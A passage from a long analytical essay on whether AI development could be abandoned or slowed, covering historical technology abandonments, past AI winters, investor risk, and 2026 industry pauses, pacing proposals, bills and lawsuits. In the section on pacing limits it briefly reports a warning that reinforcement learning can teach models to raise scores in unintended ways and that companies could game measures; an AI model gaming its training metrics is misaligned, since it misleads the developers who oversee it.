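| 5 | 0.24% | 5.2% |
| 20 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 5.0% |

The first few uses greatly reduce the risk of abandonment. After about five, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause, and another fifteen uses or another thousand would barely change it. A long list of things AI can do therefore answers the worry that customers will lose interest one by one, but not the worry that an event would affect all of them together.

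The assumption that fields are independent is also generous for AI. A law firm and a hospital may use the same company's model, running on the same kind of chip. If that model became unavailable or unaffordable, both would lose it. In a recession, both might cut their spending at the same time.

### Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs

Some widely used materials have declined across many uses for a single reason. Builders and manufacturers put asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists fire, into insulation, roofing, cement pipes, brake linings and protective clothing, but it causes lung disease and cancer. Britain first restricted asbestos dust in 1931 but did not ban the material completely until 1999. More than 60 countries have now banned it. World production has fallen from a peak of almost 5 million tonnes a year in the late 1970s to little more than 1 million, much of it in Russia.

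Leaded petrol had one use, but almost every driver depended on it. From the 1920s, refiners added a lead compound to stop fuel from igniting too early in the engine, although lead damages the brain. In 1975, American carmakers began fitting most new cars with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Many small propeller aircraft still burn leaded fuel because their engines are hard to run safely on anything else.

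Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the closest match to the calculation. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and plastic foam, and to clean electronic circuits. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and soon tightened the limits. Rich countries had ended nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries followed by 2010. The uses had little to do with one another, but they all released the same gases into the same atmosphere, so having many uses made the damage worse and did not protect CFCs from abandonment.

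These cases show that people sometimes give up a technology with many uses. But people found substitutes for nearly all of those uses, and still have refrigerators and brakes, so the cases do not refute the narrower claim that people never give up a widely useful technology that has no good substitute. Some of the substitutes, however, were not ready when the pressure to stop began. DuPont, a chemical company, looked for CFC replacements in the 1970s, shelved much of that work around 1980, when strict regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty looked probable. Regulation helped create the substitutes that made regulation practical, much as subsidies helped develop renewable energy.

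Having many uses did slow the abandonment of these materials. Each use needed its own replacement, since a substitute that works in a brake lining may not work in a roof, and the exceptions lasted longest where replacement was hardest. The nearest parallel for AI would be to replace one way of building it with another that does the same work with less danger. That would end a particular design, but progress in AI might continue.

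### Is "general-purpose" a label for winners?

Atomic energy is a harder case, because people expected it to become a general-purpose technology. Electricity was supposed to be its biggest use, and in 1954 Lewis Strauss, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that it would be "too cheap to meter". Engineers also worked on reactors for ships, aircraft and rockets. Most of these uses ended for separate reasons. The nuclear-powered bomber was too heavy and the NERVA rocket had no mission, but submarines still run on reactors and doctors still use radioactive materials.

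In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, Ruttan (2006) lists six general-purpose technologies that American military spending helped to create: nuclear power, aircraft, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space technology. He recalls that in the mid-1970s nobody expected the American nuclear industry to stop expanding by the end of the decade. If he is right to include nuclear power, a general-purpose technology can stop expanding in the world's largest economy within a few years.

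Other economists would leave nuclear power off the list. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, use six criteria for a general-purpose technology, one of which is that it has no close substitutes. Nuclear power probably wouldn't qualify, because a reactor's electricity is the same as a coal plant's. They also use this criterion to answer the economic historian Alexander Field, who objected that felt-tipped pens are general-purpose too. They reply that pens don't count because they have many close substitutes.

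This makes the label a poor basis for a forecast. If a technology qualifies only while it has no close substitute, it loses the label when people replace it, so "people do not replace general-purpose technologies" is partly true by definition. Better technologies have also displaced some that had the label. Bekar and colleagues note that the three-masted sailing ship, which they count as a general-purpose technology, has almost completely disappeared, and that the Victorian steam engine survives only in niches.

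Economists also recognize general-purpose technologies late. Bekar and colleagues say that the computer was clearly not one in 1950 and clearly was by 1990. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the characteristics of a general-purpose technology, but engineers have not made them efficient enough to spread through the economy. Ruttan admits in Issues in Science and Technology that in the mid-1970s he would have missed the commercial potential of AI research, although the US military had been funding it since the early 1960s. A list of general-purpose technologies compiled today therefore includes steam, electricity and the internet, but omits most of the candidates that fell short of expectations.

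Bekar and colleagues designed the category to help economists study growth, and they accept that its boundaries are unclear. The circularity matters only when someone uses the category to predict survival. AI is also less exposed to this objection than atomic energy was. In 1954 hardly anyone outside government used nuclear power, so its many uses were still a prediction. AI already has customers in many occupations, though how much more they will get from the next generation of models remains a prediction.

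### Keeping a tool without improving it

People who reply to the historical argument often argue that because people will keep using AI, they will keep improving it. Ruttan's history gives reasons to separate these two claims. He observes that general-purpose technologies often mature or stagnate after their early growth, and researchers then have to work harder for smaller gains. Coal-fired power stations reached that point around 1960, with generating units of about 1,000 megawatts, and commercial jets reached it in 1969 with the Boeing 747.

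Nobody gave up electricity or flying. Later airliners fly no faster than the 747 did, but they burn much less fuel per passenger, so Ruttan overstates how mature jets were. Wide use kept both technologies in service, but some kinds of progress still stopped. In other cases a new approach restarted progress, as when jets replaced propellers or microprocessors took over from mainframe computers. AI could follow either pattern.

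The imaginary technology with 20 uses shows why improvement is more fragile than use. Suppose again that each use has an independent 30% chance of being dropped, that every use brings in the same income, and that there is no common cause. For the technology to survive at all, one use is enough. Improving it takes more money:

| Uses that must survive to pay for the next version | Chance that too few do |
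|---|---|
| At least 1 of 20 | 3.5 in 100 billion |
| At least 10 of 20 | 1.7% |
| At least 15 of 20 | 58% |

The figures in the table come from adding up the chances of each possible number of losses. On average 14 of the 20 uses survive, so a company that needs the income from 15 will fall short more often than not, even though the technology is in almost no danger of disappearing. If one use brought in most of the money, the other 19 would help even less. A real company could raise prices, find new uses or borrow, so its danger is smaller than the table implies. But the number of customers who find AI useful is weak evidence of whether their payments will cover the next model.

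### Slow use is not abandonment

A technology can also seem to be failing while people are still learning to use it. In factories around 1900, one large steam engine typically drove the machines through overhead shafts and belts. Electricity let owners put a small motor on each machine instead. Newport's *On the Dynamo and Email* summarises the economist Paul David's finding that this obvious improvement took decades to spread after practical electrical generation became available.

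Much of the gain came from rearranging the machines. Under the old system, the machines that needed the most power had to stand near the main shaft. Bekar and colleagues explain that once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange them in the order workers used them, which helped make Ford's assembly line possible. Someone who judged electricity by factory productivity in 1900 would have badly underestimated it. Ruttan credits electric utilities with nearly half of American productivity growth between the early 1920s and the late 1950s.

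Steam was also slow to affect economic growth. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its effect came only after 1830, partly because the industries using it were at first a small share of the economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to follow the same pattern, with its largest effects arriving over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not unimportant. They divide the process into four stages, which Narayanan illustrates in a set of slides on the paper. First, researchers develop a method, such as a language model. A company then turns it into a product, such as a code editor. Individuals start to use the product, for example to write simple apps. Last, organisations and laws adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model mostly speeds up the first.

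The slides also show that in the early period of generative AI, about 40% of American adults used it, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Averaged across all workers, that is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week.

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes that Narayanan and Kapoor analyse highly consequential tasks separately from the rest. This distinction matters in medicine. Baily and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists had trouble judging how far to trust AI, so radiologists and AI working together gave disappointing results. A more accurate model would not necessarily solve this, because doctors would still have to learn when to rely on it. In a guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the more extreme example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious disadvantages of not replacing it.

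Critics dispute how much this history proves. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because AI can already write some of the software a company needs in order to use it, whereas electric motors could not help factory owners work out where to put them. This may shorten the delay in adoption, though it will not make a legislature or a hospital board decide much faster.

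Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI's effects will come slowly, even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They do not claim that AI research will stall, and they say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the forecast. Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that society is abandoning AI.

Slow adoption could still interrupt frontier AI development. A factory owner in 1900 could wait twenty years to install new motors and get better, cheaper ones, but investors in frontier AI have to pay for data centres and training years before most customers have reorganised their work around the results. If the income arrives in the 2040s, those who invested in the 2020s may have run out of money or patience by then, even if AI proves as useful as its supporters expect.

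## Why did AI research itself lose support in the past?

If today's investors in frontier AI lost patience, they would not be the field's first sponsors to do so. Researchers have promoted AI as a general tool since the 1950s, yet it has gone through AI winters, periods when research funding and interest fell sharply. If broad usefulness protects a technology, why did it not protect AI then?

### Translating Russian by computer

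In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating a few carefully chosen Russian sentences into readable English. For about the next decade, the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency paid researchers to extend this to any Russian scientific article. The goal was to produce translations indistinguishable from an American scientist's own writing.

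In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the three agencies. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, was already sceptical of promises about computers. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, describes a 1961 panel discussion at which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually be able to read, and Pierce asked whether he would live that long.

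ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had produced useful machine translation of general scientific text and nobody was about to. In one test, people reading unedited computer translations of physics papers were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than readers of human translations. One system translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". At Georgetown, having editors correct the output took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

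There was also no shortage of human translators. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that one government service had 4,000 under contract and used only about 300 in an average month. Human translators were therefore an excellent substitute for machine translation, so its loss of funding fits the claim that societies drop only what they can replace.

ALPAC held that agencies could justify funding the research either as challenging science relevant to their work or by a clear promise of early practical gains. It judged that they had funded it mostly for the practical gains, and it did not expect any. It estimated that the government had spent $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer, because the larger figure includes other research and probably a lot of computer equipment.

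The cuts had begun before the committee reported. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that sponsors had been losing confidence and spending less for four or five years, and Georgetown had received nothing since 1963. After the report, the American government gave machine translation little money for about twenty years. A project at Wayne State University lasted until 1972 and one at the University of Texas until 1975.

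Pierce wanted some computer research on language to continue. He recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on it as basic science, about twice the yearly cost of machine translation by Hutchins's estimate. Machine translation also had some satisfied users, but too few to sustain a national research programme. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly read the unedited output because it arrived much faster than a human translation.

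### The Lighthill report

British AI research depended heavily on the Science Research Council, a public funding body, and its leading centre was Edinburgh University. By the early 1970s Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer, and its senior AI researchers were quarrelling over the aims of their field. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who did not work on AI, for an independent opinion, but Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given him an initial steer.

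The council published his survey, with comments from four other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill supported research on automating particular tasks and on using computers to model the brain. He saw little value in what he called building robots, the work meant to unite the two in a single science of intelligence. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose, human-scale machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and he thought it wise to compare such predictions with how earlier ones had turned out.

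His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion: the number of possibilities a program must search grows rapidly as a problem gets larger. If a robot has 10 options at each step, there are 10 billion possible 10-step plans, and a computer 1,000 times faster can search only three steps further. Programs did better when people supplied detailed knowledge of the problem, as chemists had for a program that worked out the structure of molecules. But a program built on knowledge of chemistry was no use for anything else, so this success weakened the case for AI as a general tool.

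Lighthill was largely right about the methods of his time but too pessimistic about what others would achieve. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters by computer appeared "completely out of reach", but by 1996 banks had machines that could read handwritten digits on cheques.

According to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support at all but two universities. *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007) describes a loss of confidence that lasted about a decade. Howe led Edinburgh's AI department for much of that time. The department had four academic staff when the government's Alvey programme began in 1983, and it grew quickly to fifteen.

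The collapse in support for AI research in the 1970s was mainly British, though many accounts describe an AI winter everywhere. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, disputes those accounts. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest better than it measures funding, and some leading laboratories did suffer after Congress told the Pentagon's research agency, later called DARPA, to fund only work with a direct military purpose.

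According to Haigh, AI was so vulnerable to decisions like these because a handful of laboratories did most of the early work, needed costly computers, and had produced almost nothing that a company could sell. Researchers therefore had to keep persuading a few rich sponsors that a great success was close.

### Expert systems and Strategic Computing

In the 1980s AI became a commercial product in the form of expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. The best known was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn a customer's requirements into a workable set of parts. It started with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Start-ups sold similar software, along with workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language many AI researchers preferred. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser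 quotes, the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Governments also invested in AI, partly because Japan had announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. In 1983 DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management* explains that officials doubted they could win support in Washington for a general research programme. They therefore based their proposal on three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles.

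In 1984 the computer scientist Drew McDermott described to a conference a scenario in which, within five years, the vehicles failed, the start-ups closed, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He called it unlikely and said that some people had named it the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

Much of it came true. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to faster computers for numerical work. Its speech-recognition research had gone well, but other projects had disappointed, and the government was cutting budgets. *Between the Booms*, in the same magazine, reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

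The market for expert systems collapsed even though some of them worked. Companies that bought software to replace experts found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. At an illustrative $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, well below the savings DEC reported. DEC could afford that, but most companies could not, especially when AI specialists were scarce and expensive. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the collapse to expert systems' need for special machines, which could not compete with cheap desktop computers.

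This episode is harder than the earlier ones to reconcile with the view that usefulness protects a technology. Expert systems had customers, and the best systems paid for themselves. But the industry had grown on the expectation that they would work almost as well everywhere else. When that proved wrong, investors left, although companies kept using rule-based software and called it "business logic".

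### Who made the extreme forecasts?

Muehlhauser went back to many of the original predictions about AI and found that the familiar story about them is only partly true. In that story, AI researchers promised human-level machines within a few years, failed, and made the same promise again in the 1980s.

Hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and the boldest forecasts came from a few prominent people. Good, the statistician whose argument Chalmers later used, guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to around 1994. That year *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. This is one of the most quoted forecasts, but its attribution is doubtful, because Minsky denied saying it and the article contained plain errors, such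 as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

Many others expected a longer wait. A survey in 1972 asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence:

| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within decades. One collection of forecasts includes only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and all three were based on extrapolating computer power. People in the 1980s were mostly excited about narrow, profitable programs. Those who lost money on expert systems were therefore not investing in human-level AI, and their losses are weak evidence about whether it was possible.

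Researchers had good reason to become cautious, and anyone who doubted in 1975 that human-level AI would exist by 2000 was right. But some took this caution too far and dismissed methods that had not yet been fairly tested. A leading 1983 textbook covered neural networks in two sentences, stating that no attempt to build learning programs from random networks had succeeded.

### Neural networks and the hardware lottery

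A neural network learns by adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the examples it has seen. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built one with military funding, the Mark I Perceptron, which had a 400-pixel camera and 512 adjustable weights. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what neural networks with only one layer of weights cannot do.

Suppose a network should answer yes when exactly one of two switches is on. It counts each switch as 1 if on and 0 if off, multiplies it by a weight (w₁ or w₂), adds the results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold t. With both switches off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so t cannot be negative. With one switch on, the answer must be yes, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. But then

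w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t,

so the network also answers yes when both switches are on, which is wrong.

A second layer of weights removes this limit, but researchers then needed a practical way to train both layers. Funding for neural networks fell to almost nothing. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* how to train every layer by working backwards from the network's errors to correct the weights. Rumelhart worked in psychology, and others continued in engineering departments or called their work pattern recognition. Bell Labs developed networks that read cheques. Even so, neural networks remained a minor part of AI until the 2010s.

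In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker called one cause of such neglect the "hardware lottery". She argued that a research idea can win out over a better one because it suits the hardware and software people already have. Training a neural network takes huge numbers of simple calculations that can run at the same time, whereas ordinary processors mostly did calculations in sequence. Graphics chips, developed for video games, happened to suit neural networks. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, researchers trained one of that size on three computers with graphics chips.

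Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had similarly suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns efficiently might need a different type of computer. Lisp workstations were on the losing side of the lottery. Their makers built hardware to suit their preferred kind of AI, but desktop computers sold in far greater numbers and soon offered better value.

Hardware explains only part of the delay. Minsky and Papert's result would have held on any computer, and neural networks also needed a training method and large collections of examples. But Hooker's argument shows how a sponsor can misjudge an idea by testing it on the wrong machines. Many people took a poor result in 1970 as evidence about neural networks in general, when it was only evidence about how they performed on the computers of the time.

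### Abandonment or delay?

American machine translation research was nearly abandoned in the late 1960s. It revived in the 1980s, as Hutchins recounts in *Machine Translation*, and anyone with a phone can now translate a web page for free. AI research as a whole never came so close to being abandoned. During a decade of little funding, Edinburgh's small department produced a widely used version of the programming language Prolog, which strongly influenced the Japanese plan that later frightened Western governments into funding AI again.

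It is hard to say how much the cuts delayed AI research. Dafoe's argument about neural networks suggests that the delay may have been short, because computing was too expensive for the methods that eventually worked. In 1984 IBM had a system that could reliably transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. More funding in 1975 would not have made chips cheap, but it might have trained more researchers and produced better methods sooner. Some of the delay was therefore probably avoidable.

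Small groups could keep AI research going when funding was low because much of the work needed only a few people and a shared computer. A group that small could not train today's largest models, so this history is good evidence that AI research would survive another loss of funding, but poor evidence that frontier development would.

### What would a doubtful funder keep?

Until the 1980s, sponsors paid almost entirely for what AI might become. The expectation that AI would be useful protected the research only as long as sponsors believed it. AI is now in wide use, and a government or company that gave it up would lose something it already has. None of the earlier sponsors faced a loss on that scale, so the AI winters do not show that people would stop using AI today.

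They do suggest which work would lose its money first:

| Decision | What people kept or wanted to keep | What they stopped or wanted to stop |
|---|---|---|
| ALPAC, 1966 | Computer-made glossaries for translators, basic research on language | Research aimed at fully automatic translation |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Automation of particular tasks, computer models of the brain | Robots meant to lead to general intelligence |
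| DARPA, from 1987 | Faster computers | The self-driving vehicle |
| Companies, around 1990 | Rule-based software under other names | Much of their investment in new expert systems |

Funders tended to keep tools that worked and research with a clear purpose of its own, and to cut expensive projects that depended on results promised for the distant future. A funder who doubted the next generation of AI models would probably still pay to run the present ones, make them cheaper and adapt them to particular jobs. Small experiments might survive too, but the largest training runs would be the obvious thing to cut.

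Income from present models does not by itself change that decision. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to develop and would bring in an extra $30 billion if it turned out much better than the old one, and nothing otherwise. The investment breaks even if the chance of success is

10 / 30 ≈ 33%.

This holds whether the company earns $1 billion or $50 billion from its existing model, as long as those sales would continue without the new one. The existing income helps the company pay for the new model but doesn't make that model more likely to be worth the money.

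Competition lowers the required chance of success. If the company would lose $20 billion of its existing sales to a rival unless it had a better model of its own, success is worth $50 billion, and a 20% chance is enough. A funder with serious doubts might then keep paying for fear of its rivals. But if every company's investors lost confidence at once, no rival would be about to release a better model, and the required chance would rise back to 33%.

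## What could slow or stop AI development now?

In the AI winters, a few sponsors could deprive the field of money by changing their minds. Many more people can affect AI development today, including lenders, legislators, judges, voters and the staff of a few chip factories. Their actions could lead to three different outcomes. People might stop using today's models, keep using them but stop training stronger ones, or keep improving AI up to some limit but refuse to build superintelligence, which in Chalmers's argument means systems far beyond human ability. None of the main proposals of 2026 is to stop using today's models, so the serious dispute is over whether to train stronger models and whether to build superintelligence.

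### What keeps AI going

In September 2026 OpenAI reported in *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 13 each year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent.

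Some models would be hard to withdraw even if governments wanted to. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees complained that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were using Chinese models with downloadable weights. They warned that removing such models later would take years (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

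All this protects the use of AI better than it protects the training of new models. For example, as prices fall, a customer who is happy with last year's abilities can soon get them for very little, so a developer needs a better model to keep charging high prices. But the better model will earn less if most customers are happy with last year's abilities.

Rivalry between the United States and China pushes more directly towards stronger systems, because a government that fears falling behind does not need to make a profit. President Trump sees the AI industry as critical to global competition and as a driver of the American stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

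### If investors lose confidence

AI companies and data centre owners borrow much of the money for their expansion. In July 2026 the Bank of England said that investors' bets on AI would pay off only with widespread profitable adoption, effective construction of new infrastructure, and easy access to finance (Cyprus Mail, *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets*, 2026). These conditions are linked, because lenders become wary when customers are slow to arrive or construction runs late.

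By November the Bank was more worried. Milliken and Seers reported in the Reuters story *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. The Bank called the industry's financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Nvidia, for example, financially backs other companies in the AI supply chain. If one of them could not pay its debts, Nvidia might lose money as well as a customer, and its troubles would then alarm lenders to similar companies. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* adds that some private lenders are already more selective about data-centre deals.

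Anthropic's accounts show how much depends on growth. The company made an operating loss of about $0.6 billion in the third quarter. Its spending commitments and planned investments came to $895 billion, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. Many of these are contracts for computing power that Anthropic cannot cancel. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, the company would take in

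4 × $17 billion = $68 billion

over the next year, slightly less than the $70 billion due, and it has other costs as well. If revenue instead kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third, Anthropic would take in about $200 billion.

Anthropic could still survive a bad year. It held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Digitec expected Anthropic's initial public offering to add more than $100 billion. Companies that must keep borrowing to finish data centres would run short of money much sooner.

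If investors lost confidence, companies would probably cancel planned data centres first, then shrink the largest training runs, and only later reduce the use of existing models. Millions of working chips would remain. If their owners went bankrupt, someone could buy the chips cheaply and rent them out for less, which would help any developer that still wanted to train models. A financial reversal is therefore more likely to slow frontier AI for some years than to end it. The Bank of England did not predict a crash, and it judged in July that British banks remained resilient.

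### Limits that companies set for themselves

Some leading companies have begun to slow down voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman agreed (Republic World, *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*). That month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The company said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

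On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two rules for the whole industry. Developers would accept limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and would raise those limits over time. They would also have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the proposal would restrict superintelligence and perhaps slow training, but not end it.

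OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity. Developers first pretrain a language model by having it predict the next word in a huge body of text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N words that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking at random from four words. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants each company to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

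Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures. But he pointed out that pretraining loss takes no account of the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his comparison of several OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index:

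| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure, or respond to it by doing more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to raise its score in ways its developers didn't intend. He would rather combine several checks, including tests of finished models, independent auditors working inside the companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to help build the next one.

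Anthropic has adopted a short version of that waiting period, saying it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for such work. It wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. It also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The post accepts that the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in a stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The filing also warned that safety measures could let competitors gain ground.

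Anthropic hopes that rivals will copy its safety practices, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to build superintelligence, it also encourages them to race. The pauses of 2026 fit his argument fairly well, since they lasted weeks or months and the companies meant to resume. Competitors would find a longer pause much harder to keep without a law that bound them all. An agreement between them to hold back products might also break competition law unless a government approved it.

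### Congress and the courts

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in how far they reach into a company's work:

| Bill | Main requirement | What it could restrict |
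|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Public use of new models |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government testing before release or use inside the company | Use, and the pace of training |

A company that could not release a model could still train it and use it to do research. Korzekwa raised this problem in his essay for AI Impacts, noting that developers might be able to advance towards dangerous systems with very little deployment. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with it, because regulators could require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow or how much it puts into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

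Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If model scores on Epoch AI's index kept rising by 14 points a year, they would rise by 21 points over those 18 months, about the same as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 in Kaplan's comparison.

The politics have become more favourable to such laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, in the November elections. But Trump can veto a bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far.

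However, a veto is not certain. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what Trump's administration already does, and the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can agree on measures against catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further than the three bills by proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence.

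On November 12 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the technology. A court order could stop work much sooner than a new law. But judges would have to extend laws on business conduct to the future of a whole industry, and the companies would appeal.

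A lawsuit can also discourage investment without succeeding. Maas writes on Verfassungsblog that people in England did not pursue mechanised sawmills for centuries because of a widespread but mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them. AI companies have enough lawyers to avoid a mistake like that, but lenders could still charge an AI company more for a loan while a lawsuit threatened to close its main business.

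### The campaign against data centres

Opponents of data centres have had more success so far than opponents of AI. New York began a one-year moratorium on new data centres in July 2026, and some in the industry feared it would embolden Democrats elsewhere (Long and Webb, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, 2026). By December, a bill with strict new rules was on its way to New York's governor (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*, 2026). In Colorado, at least 18 cities and towns have passed moratoria (Colorado Capitol News Alliance, *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers*, 2026).

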